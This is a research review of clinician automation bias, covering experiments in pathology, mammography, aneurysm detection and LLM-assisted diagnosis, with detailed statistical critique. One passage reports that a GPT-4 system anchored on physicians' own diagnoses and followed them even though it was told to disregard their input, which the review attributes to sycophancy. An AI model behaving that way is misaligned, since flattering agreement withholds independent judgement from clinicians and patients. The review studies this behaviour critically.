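The 7% negative consultation rate in pathology comes from an experiment that used the real mistakes of a working AI system. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers had trained the AI on one set of breast-cancer images and used it on images from that set and others. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest, as real systems often do on unfamiliar data.

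In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert moved across the 25% threshold to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these moves corrected an error, and 38 introduced one (negative consultations). By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it. With unlimited time, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The two results are compatible because most of the improvement came from changes that did not cross the threshold.

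For half of the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. Those made under time pressure were further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average against 19.4, and Rosbach's group conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak, because with only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely within each group, a difference of eight points could easily be chance.

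There is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance in general. On the 0-to-1 measure of how far each estimate moved towards the AI, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. A shift of that size would seldom move an estimate across the 25% line, which may be why the number of negative consultations did not change. It is also uncertain how well a countdown on each image imitates time pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

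In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues increased the demands on students by using eight medicines instead of three in some scenarios and interrupting others with a dose calculation. Neither change significantly affected the errors that wrong alerts caused. The students were already making so many of these errors that there may have been little room for more.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

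Experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice less, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. In the study by Hedman's group, experience helped only a little. On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, and from 35% to 17% among students. The experienced doctors lost slightly more in percentage points because they started with more right answers. The published automation-bias ratios, 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.4 for the students, imply that the two groups abandoned about 47% and 58% of the right answers that wrong advice could have overturned. These figures contradict the group's statement that their most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

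The pathology experiment shows a similar tendency. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands by experience, from under five years to over 15. Measured reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up, or 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest, although the lowest band had only two people. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. However, the measure covers both good and bad advice, so a senior pathologist who relies less on the AI may also be missing corrections.

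The autism study hints at that drawback. When the tool was wrong, trainees were wrong in all four decisions, while fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. But when the tool was right, trainees did better, deciding correctly 69% of the time against 56% for the trained clinicians. Leroy and colleagues suggest that experts may trust their own judgment of a case too much, which is plausible but hard to establish from so few decisions.

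The sharpest contrast comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program that marks aneurysms (bulges in a weakened artery wall). The program raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The three beginners, who had at most a year of training in reading brain scans, rated the falsely flagged vessel as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The three general radiologists went from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The three specialists in brain imaging stayed at 19.

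The beginners also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times for these false alarms, up from nine. But the program helped them most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups were already close to 100% without it. A beginner who learned to distrust the program would avoid some unnecessary scans but might go back to missing aneurysms.

### What clinicians miss when the AI flags nothing

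Experience may help less when the AI misses a finding. A specialist can inspect a flagged vessel and recognise a harmless loop, but a missing flag doesn't show where to look. The readers in the eye-tracking study of breast screening had a median of 14 years of experience, but still missed many more cancers when the AI missed them.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), readers assessed 60 examinations twice, six weeks apart, once unaided and once with prompts from Lunit, a commercial AI system. Fourteen of the examinations showed cancers that Lunit had missed. On those 14, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with prompts, so a typical reader found ten of the cancers alone and five or six with the AI.

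On another 14 examinations, Lunit had flagged healthy tissue. The readers correctly passed a median of 39% of these women as healthy with the AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious on their own. Only two did so with the AI, even though it displayed three prompts. The prompts had suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and the readers may have found the low scores reassuring.

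Another possible explanation is that the readers became more reluctant to call women back in the second round. That would have both lowered detection of the missed cancers and raised accuracy on the false alarms. The design cannot rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first.

The eye-tracking data suggest that the readers searched a little less with the AI. On the cancers that Lunit had missed, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This difference is small compared with the fall in detection, so reduced searching probably explains only part of that fall. Lyell and colleagues mention human-factors experiments in which some people followed wrong automation even after viewing all the information they needed to recognise the error.

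In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Searching less is therefore not always a mistake, but it becomes harmful when the cancer is in an area the AI left unmarked.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the AI misses a cancer, which happens far less in ordinary screening than in the eye-tracking study. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with standard reading. If omission errors had outweighed this gain, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds in the AI group, but the rate was 1.55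 per thousand women, against 1.76 with standard reading. Some radiologists may well have missed cancers because the AI did, but they missed no more overall than under the standard method.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts | 77.8% of dangers missed | 49.1% with no alerts |
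| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms | 19.8% to 45.5% rated correctly | 79.7% to 82.3% with right advice |
| Hedman and colleagues | 259 doctors and students | 3 of 21 photographs | 25% diagnosed correctly | 41% for the same photographs unaided |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees | 10 of 42 decisions | 40.0% correct | 62.5% with right advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Negative consultations in 7% of all estimates | Own earlier estimates |
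| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | Beginners rated 7 of 30 flagged vessels certainly normal | 19 of 30 unaided |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 examinations | 39% of AI-missed cancers found | 71% unaided |

A single experiment can produce most of this range, depending on the denominator and comparison used. In the ear-infection study, participants gave up 54% of the right answers at risk, but the answers they gave up were only 3% of all their judgements. The drop in accuracy was 16 or 58 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

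Comparing each result with unaided performance, where available, is fairer, but the effects still differ greatly. Measured this way, wrong advice lowered performance by 16 points in the ear-infection study and 32 in breast screening. In the prescribing experiment, it raised the rate of missed dangers by 29 points and of withheld medicines by 57. For false alarms on brain scans, the loss ranged from zero among specialists to 40 points among beginners.

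Trust that participants built up beforehand may explain some of the rest. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct detections before they began, explicitly to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the scan. Hedman's participants knew nothing about their AI, and wrong advice hurt their performance less. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none varied trust on its own.

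Trust would probably develop differently in a clinic, partly because errors would be more or less frequent there than in an experiment. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. A program that caught 95% of aneurysms and falsely flagged 10% of healthy people would raise 19 true alarms and 98 false ones per thousand scans. Radiologists who saw about five false alarms for every true one might soon learn to ignore the program, in which case the beginners' credulity in Kim's experiment would be a poor guide to their later behaviour. If the program were almost always right, they might instead stop checking its advice.

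Clinicians also have less reason to defend their own answer when a case is difficult. On the three photographs where Hedman's AI was wrong, participants' unaided confidence averaged 3.2 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.0 on the others. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the adviser is usually right. But difficulty cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice, because the prescribing mistakes in Lyell's scenarios were unambiguous and the students had a reliable reference at hand.

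The realism of the task seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little reason to take care, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with medical or similar expertise a task outside their normal work. The three in which experts did a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the survey's count is slightly off. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing realistic tasks.

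Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who lack an incentive to check. That may be true of crowd workers, but it fits the medical experiments less well, because the mammography and screening readers were specialists doing a version of their daily work, and wrong advice was associated with some of the largest drops in performance. A small study that finds no bias may have included too few wrong outputs to detect it.

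Clinicians may follow wrong AI advice either less or more often with real patients than in experiments. Rosbach's group warn that their experts may have been less diligent than at work, which would make the experiment overstate the problem. But two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up anything the AI flagged, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. An experiment in which nobody can be sued would tend to understate that kind of compliance.

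## Do doctors follow wrong advice from language models, and does it matter that a machine gave it?

A program that reads scans usually gives a mark or a score. A language model also gives reasons, and these can be wrong too. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, one case was a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI advice gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the physicians had never received. The researchers had planted the error. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, recounts the case from the trial's supplement.

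### The trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

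Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the responses.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points.

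MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the scoring behind the first row. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They earned one point for every plausible diagnosis and one for every correct response about the findings. They then chose the most likely diagnosis, which earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was reasonable and none if it was wrong. They could also propose up to three next steps, each earning one point if correct or half a point if partly correct.

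If each diagnosis carries one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum is 30, and the leading diagnosis accounts for 60% of it. So the two rows of the table largely measure the same thing. The weighting also makes the 14 points hard to compare with results from similar trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used a 19-point scheme in which the final diagnosis earns two points. A physician who got everything right except the final diagnosis would score 89% on that scheme and 40% on Qazi's.

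The 14 points also seem to be an average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where their advice was the same, the gap on the other three was about 28 points in reasoning scores and 37 for the leading diagnosis. Physicians given wrong advice would then still have chosen the right diagnosis in a little over half of those cases. If the errors affected only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, the gap in reasoning scores among those physicians was about 40 points.

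These are rough estimates. A physician who noticed one planted error might have distrusted the correct advice in the next case, which would spread the harm over all six cases. According to the registry entry, which Syfrah (2025) also reproduces, the team will not share individual participants' data, so outsiders cannot check how much each case contributed to the gap.

The confidence interval is fairly narrow for a trial with 22 people in each group, but it probably does not reflect how much depends on the choice of errors. With only three altered cases, one error that was unusually easy or hard to spot could move the result a good deal. The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it. (The same group later ran a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*,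 to test whether a behavioural nudge reduces automation bias.)

### Misled, or just not helped?

The registry entry uses the difference between the groups as the measure of automation bias. But the control group had correct advice, so, as in the mammography experiment, the gap combines the help that the other group missed with the harm from being misled. Suppose physicians scored 85% on these cases with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 80% alone, 5 of the 28 points are lost help and 23 are harm; if they would have scored 60% alone, 25 are lost help and 3 are harm. Qazi's trial had no unaided group, so its results can't show how much of the gap was harm.

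Other trials give mixed results on how much language models help. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by Qazi's group with 60 AI-trained physicians, tested whether such training improves reasoning when physicians have a language model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, cites recent work suggesting that physicians with AI-literacy training may benefit more. All of Qazi's participants had this training, so losing the model's help could well explain a large part of the gap.

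That 2026 experiment also handles the problem better, because it measured how often doctors reached the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. Doctors carried out simulated consultations while a voice-based AI produced diagnostic suggestions, which were shown to some doctors and hidden from others. The doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they didn't.

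So in most cases where doctors appeared to follow the AI, they would probably have given the same answer anyway. The difference of 16 points is the better estimate of the AI's influence, and it could be due to chance (P = .09), with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 36 points. The 40% may be as high as it is, for an answer those doctors never saw, because the AI worked from the same consultation as the doctor. If the doctor failed to ask a crucial question, both would have lacked that information.

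### The objection that any wrong information would do this

Even if a trial with an unaided group found that wrong advice did harm, that would not show that the harm had anything to do with automation. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make this objection to Qazi's conclusion, arguing that inaccurate information of any kind harms diagnostic reasoning, so a lower score after inaccurate AI advice need not be automation bias.

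The ALS case shows why the objection is plausible. A physician who reads that an electromyogram supports ALS has received false information about the patient. Many careful doctors would have believed the same sentence in a neurologist's referral letter, and it would have changed their diagnosis in the same way. The trial has no group that received the same errors from a person, so it cannot show that the machine made any difference.

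The objection is weaker against the claim that physicians stopped checking. Automation bias usually means relying on automated advice in place of one's own checking, whether or not people are more careful with advice from colleagues. A doctor who skips the blood results because ChatGPT has already given an answer fits this definition, even if a consultant's note would have had the same effect. But Qazi's scores measure what physicians concluded, and a physician who checked carefully and was persuaded by false evidence could also score low. To establish automation bias in the strict sense, researchers would need a record of what the physicians looked up or reread.

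The remedy depends on which account is right. If doctors trust machines too readily, warnings about AI or training in its weaknesses might help. If they are vulnerable to any confident but wrong second opinion, the remedy would have to make the claims themselves easier to check, and it should work for human advice too.

### The same advice with a different label

The objection can be tested by giving doctors identical advice and changing only its stated source. The quantity of interest is then

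Machine-specific effect = share of wrong advice followed when the label is "AI" − share followed when the label is "human"

If doctors follow 40% of the wrong advice under both labels, the effect is zero, however harmful the advice is.

Gaube and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2021, before ChatGPT existed (*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*). They showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to radiologists and to physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They varied whether the advice was correct and whether it appeared to come from an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Human experts wrote all the advice, so the wording could not give the source away.

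Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate, whichever label it carried. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, while the physicians with less expertise in X-rays did not. The radiologists' stated distrust of AI therefore did not protect them from its errors. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would predict this result, which is also a reason not to use questionnaires about trust to forecast what clinicians will do.

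A later X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, similarly interprets the earlier research as showing that people often rely heavily on any advice they receive and fail to dismiss it when it is inaccurate.

A recent study had similar results, which is useful because doctors' opinion of AI may have changed since 2021. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, the senior physicians who teach at medical schools. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

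This is good evidence against a general preference for machine advice or a general aversion to it. It is weaker evidence about wrong advice, because an overall adoption rate combines right and wrong recommendations. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, doctors who adopt 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones have an adoption rate of 72%. Doctors who adopt 60 right ones and 12 wrong ones have the same rate, but they follow 50% more wrong advice.

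In *Real world human LLM interactions* (2026), physicians put 25 clinical dilemmas to three language models and rated the answers. Later they rated answers written by either a model or a person, without knowing which. Across 100 answers, the median ratings were similar in the two stages (P = .90). The researchers did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the study measured how much doctors like AI answers and provides little evidence about whether they notice errors.

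### Does it matter who gives the first opinion?

If it matters little whether advice is labelled as coming from a machine, its timing might matter more. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen earlier, occurs whatever the answer's source, and an interface designer can control what the doctor sees first.

Studies of how doctors revise their decisions show how far advice can move someone who already has an answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues studied such revisions in a trial of AI assistance, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Revisions alone can't show anchoring on the AI, because a doctor who changes an answer may have been persuaded by a good argument, and one who keeps it may be anchored on the initial judgement or simply right. Measuring the effect of order requires a second group that sees the advice first.

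Everett, Bunning and colleagues included such a group in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. One group of 27 entered the case, saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then had to keep or revise them. The system could also display a table showing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis.

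Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. The 3-point difference was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so a modest advantage for either order remains possible. Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians who went first had scored before seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone averaged 87%.

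The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. On these, physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). They may have anchored on the AI's answers, which were usually good. The researchers hypothesize that advice is more persuasive when it comes before the doctor has finished assessing the case.

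Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output, the score for actionable decisions rose afterwards in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point on a scale of four. These falls, 8% of all cases, are the trial's closest equivalent to negative consultations. The system performed well and had no planted errors, so this share is weak evidence of how physicians would cope with a worse one.

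#### The AI anchors on the doctor too

The clearest sign of anchoring in the trial was in the AI's answers. The researchers randomly selected 58 cases, half from each group, and checked whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in one of 29 cases (3%) when the AI had gone first, and in 14 of 29 (48%) when the AI had seen the physician's answers. Complete agreement on next steps rose from 24% to 52%. The AI sometimes followed the physician even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's input. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because their training rewards answers that people like.

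This complicates the comparison between the two orders. Physicians who answered first could not anchor on the AI's answer, but the AI they then consulted was less independent of them. Either fact could have affected their scores. In a cleaner design, the physician and the AI would each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. Bihorac recommends that hospitals test diagnostic tools this way before buying them.

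The 3% figure counts against the idea that physicians anchor heavily on the AI. Physicians in that group saw the AI's five ranked diagnoses before writing down three of their own, and all three came from the AI's list in only one of 29 cases. They may have copied its first choice and varied the others, which would fit their better final diagnoses. The published overlap figures do not show whether they did.

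#### Deference and accuracy

Other experiments suggest that people do defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before making their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study that found this in both laypeople and clinicians. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when they first saw an explanation written by a language model.

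Answering before consulting AI doesn't necessarily make doctors more accurate. In an experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Bihorac also cites a review by Brode in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that nevertheless recommends forming an assessment before consulting AI.

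These findings are compatible, because whether deferring more helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the doctor disagree. Suppose that showing the advice first leads doctors to accept it in ten more disagreements out of every hundred. If the AI is right in eight of those ten, the doctors gain eight correct answers and lose two. If it is right in four, they gain four and lose six. The AI in Everett's study outscored the physicians, so if showing its advice first made them defer more, that would probably look harmless or even helpful. With Qazi's altered advice, the same order could have done considerable harm, but no one has yet compared the two orders on those cases.

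### What a machine-specific effect would require

None of these studies shows that doctors follow wrong advice more often because a machine gave it. Qazi's trial and the simulated consultations had no human adviser for comparison. Everett's trial varied the order but not the source. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, asked participants to accept or reject recommendations that the researchers had programmed to be right or wrong, but all of them came from a language model. Researchers did change the stated source of the advice in the X-ray experiment and the faculty study, and they found little or no difference in what doctors did.

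A convincing experiment would give doctors the same wrong advice under both labels, assigned at random, and either record their initial judgements or include an unaided group. It would also need many more decisions than Qazi's trial, which had 44 doctors. Suppose doctors follow 40% of wrong advice from an AI and 30% from a colleague. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 350 decisions with wrong advice under each label. If each doctor saw three wrong recommendations, that would take about 240 doctors. The number would be somewhat higher because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

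Changing only the label would miss another way machines might differ from human advisers, which is how they write. Human experts wrote the short advice in Gaube's study, whereas a language model produces long, fluent arguments and can invent a test result to support them. Sánchez considers it plausible that such assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. To test it, researchers would have to vary the text and keep the label the same. For instance, they could tell every doctor that the ALS diagnosis came from a specialist, but present it once as the two-line note a colleague might write and once as a page written by ChatGPT. If the page misled more doctors, the cause would be how language models write, and attributing the same text to a doctor would not make it safer.

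So there is not yet a good reason to make a simulated clinician believe advice more readily because a machine gave it. The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions is a better candidate for a separate setting. A simulation of Everett's second workflow would also have to let the AI's advice shift towards whatever the doctor had already written.

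## Does AI agreement make a clinician's mistake harder to correct?

AI agreement may well make a clinician's mistake harder to correct, but no experiment on clinicians has yet measured by how much. Researchers can count the answers that clinicians change after wrong advice, but when the AI agrees with a mistake, the clinician's answer stays the same, as it might have without the AI.

To measure the effect, researchers need a comparison:

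Effect of agreement = share of wrong answers kept when the advice agrees − share kept on a second look without advice

If doctors keep 90% of their wrong answers when the AI agrees with them, and would have kept 85% without advice, agreement accounts for 5 percentage points. When doctors rarely change their answers anyway, agreement can't have a large effect on their decisions, although it may still make them more confident.

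In the melanoma experiment, physicians kept 87% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI shared, but this is only the first of the two figures needed for the subtraction. When the AI agreed with them, they dropped wrong diagnoses almost twice as often as right ones (12.7% against 6.8%). They may have had some sense of where they had gone wrong, or they may have changed their minds more often on difficult lesions.

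Researchers can measure the effect of agreement better by giving some clinicians a second look without advice, or by choosing at random whether the advice agrees with the clinician. Random choice also separates agreement from case difficulty, because a real AI tends to make mistakes on the cases that clinicians also find hard.

### Advice chosen at random

Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, used the second approach. They gave 420 American primary care physicians a vignette about a patient with symptoms of ADHD or depression. The physicians first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for a referral, in the ADHD case, or an antidepressant, in the depression case. They then read about an invented AI tool and saw its recommendation, which the researchers had picked at random.

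| Physician's first view | Changed after the AI advised against treatment | Changed after the AI advised treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against treatment | 18.2% (AI agreed) | 66.7% (AI disagreed) |
| For treatment | 21.6% (AI disagreed) | 4.6% (AI agreed) |

Whether physicians already agreed with the AI strongly affected how often they changed their minds when it advised treatment, but made little difference when it advised against treatment. Nearly one in five physicians who had been against treatment went on to treat even though the AI agreed with them. Ryan's group suggest that physicians feel more exposed to blame if they decline an action that the AI has recommended. Whatever the reason, the effect of agreement seems to depend on the kind of advice.

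Among physicians in the experiment who favoured treatment, 4.6% changed their minds when the AI agreed with them and 21.6% when it disagreed. The experiment had no group without a recommendation, so it can't show how much of this difference comes from agreement. If 12% would have changed their minds after a second look without AI advice, agreement lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points and disagreement raised it by about 10. If only 5% would have, agreement had almost no effect. The vignettes also had no official right answer, so the experiment could measure changes of mind but not mistakes.

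Physicians underreported the AI's influence. Two-thirds of those who had opposed treatment changed their decision when the AI recommended it, but only 27% of that group said they would have decided differently without the AI. They may not have noticed its influence, or may not have wanted to admit it.

### Physicians who left shared errors alone

Much of the concern about false confirmation comes from a small study in Sweden. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 11 physicians to predict which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections, given seven facts about each child, such as earlier infections, siblings and daycare. The physicians made a prediction alone, revised it after seeing the AI's prediction, and revised it again after seeing how much weight the AI gave to each fact, explaining their thinking aloud throughout. The AI was right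 about only six of the ten children, but Rosenbacke told the physicians to assume that researchers had validated it and that it met national guidelines.

The AI contradicted the physicians' first predictions in 51 cases, and they switched in 15 of them (29%). They switched about as often when the AI was wrong (6 of 20) as when it was right (9 of 31). In the other 59 cases the AI agreed with them, and they initially changed none of their predictions, although 24 were wrong. One physician said, "I don't change where I'm already correct". The only revisions to these shared predictions came after one physician saw the AI's weights and changed two of them, correcting one mistake and introducing another.

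The remark about being "already correct" is some of the most direct evidence that physicians take the AI's agreement as proof that they are right. The count of 0 changes in 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians were revisiting predictions they had made earlier in the same interview and might have changed few of them even without advice. The 24 cases also involve only four children, the only ones the AI was wrong about.

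It is also doubtful that a second look would have helped. The physicians scored 50% alone and the AI scored 60%, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 70%, because seven of the ten children did have recurrent infections. If experienced physicians learned so little from the seven facts, rereading them carefully might not have revealed the mistake. Failing to look again would more clearly explain an uncorrected mistake in a task where anyone who checks can see the error, such as the dangerous prescriptions in the experiment with medical students.

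Rosenbacke attributes about two-thirds of all errors to false confirmation, and Rosbach and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts in the thesis put the share at about half. The physicians' final predictions were wrong in 47 cases, and in 29 of these (62%) the physician already shared the AI's wrong answer before the last step. In six of the 29, however, the physician had started with the right answer and switched to the AI's, which makes these cases negative consultations. In the other 23, the mistake was the physician's own and the AI gave the same wrong answer.

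In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the advice matched their own diagnoses. Those who reported more expertise were especially sceptical of advice that differed from their own judgement.

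The result on acceptance is expected, since accepting advice one already agrees with requires no change. The result on trust is not necessarily a bias. A psychologist who is 80% sure of a diagnosis should think that a system giving a different one is probably wrong in this case. It becomes confirmation bias when the psychologist discounts the system more than that confidence justifies. To tell whether this happens, researchers would have to know how often psychologists who are 80% sure are right, and how often the system is.

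### Do experts give more weight to an estimate close to their own?

Estimates on a scale allow a finer test because an expert can move part of the way towards the advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, experts made tumour-cell estimates without AI and then, two weeks later, with it. Rosbach and colleagues ran two analyses of these estimates.

The first covered cases where the expert's initial estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was more than five points off. The further the AI was from the expert's initial estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI. The slope was 0.61, so about six of every ten points between the expert and the AI at the start remained at the end.

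This does not yet show a preference for agreement, because an expert who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI, however far away it is, produces a slope of exactly 0.61. An expert who ignores the AI produces a slope of about 1. The researchers recognised this problem, so they ran the second analysis.

Rosbach's group conclude that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias, but they base this on the first analysis alone. The slope was 0.65 when experts had unlimited time and 0.56 when they had a ten-second countdown. If experts move a constant share of the way toward the AI's advice, these slopes mean only that they moved 35% of the way without the countdown and 44% with it. The lower slope may therefore reflect the group's earlier finding that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. The group did not test whether the two slopes differed by more than chance, or repeat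 the second analysis with and without the countdown, so the effect of time pressure on confirmation bias remains unknown.

The second analysis was the regression that compares close with distant advice, using only cases where experts were wrong both before and after seeing the advice.

| AI's estimate | Cases | Weight on the AI's estimate | Weight on the expert's first estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
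| Within 15 points of the expert's | 78 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The AI's estimate counted for more than the expert's own when the two were close, and slightly less when they were far apart. This pattern is consistent with confirmation bias, since an expert who gave the AI a constant weight would not produce it in a complete set of cases. But the way the researchers selected cases could produce the same pattern even if the weight were constant.

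Suppose the true value is 60%, the expert first said 30% and the AI says 60%. If the expert adopts the AI's estimate, the case drops out of the analysis because the expert is now right, but it stays in if the expert moves only to 35%. Among the distant estimates, the filter therefore removes some of the experts who trusted the AI most. It doesn't do this among the close estimates, because the researchers kept only those where the AI was also wrong, so an expert who adopted the AI's estimate was still wrong. This difference alone would make distant advice look less influential than it was.

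#### Could experts have produced this by ignoring the AI?

Simple persistence is harder to rule out than it seems, because people do not repeat an estimate exactly after two weeks. Suppose an image has 45% tumour cells, but a pathologist tends to see about 60%, with answers that vary by several points from day to day. In the first round, the pathologist says 52%. Two weeks later, the AI estimates 62% and the pathologist says 61%. The pathologist seems to have moved nine-tenths of the way to the AI's estimate, but might have said 61% that day anyway.

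When the AI's estimate is close to the expert's, it can be as good a guide to the expert's usual opinion as the single estimate the expert gave in the first round. A regression will then attribute some of the effect of that opinion to the AI. This is less of a problem when the AI's estimate is far from the expert's, because a distant estimate is a poor guide to the expert's usual opinion. Experts who ignored the AI could therefore still appear to give it more weight when it agreed with them.

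Persistence probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the AI clearly did influence these experts overall. But the design does not rule it out as an explanation for the difference between close and distant advice. A second unaided round would settle this. Half the experts would re-estimate the images without seeing the AI's estimates, and the researchers would run the same regression on them using those unseen estimates. Any weight the unseen estimates received would be an artefact, which the researchers could subtract.

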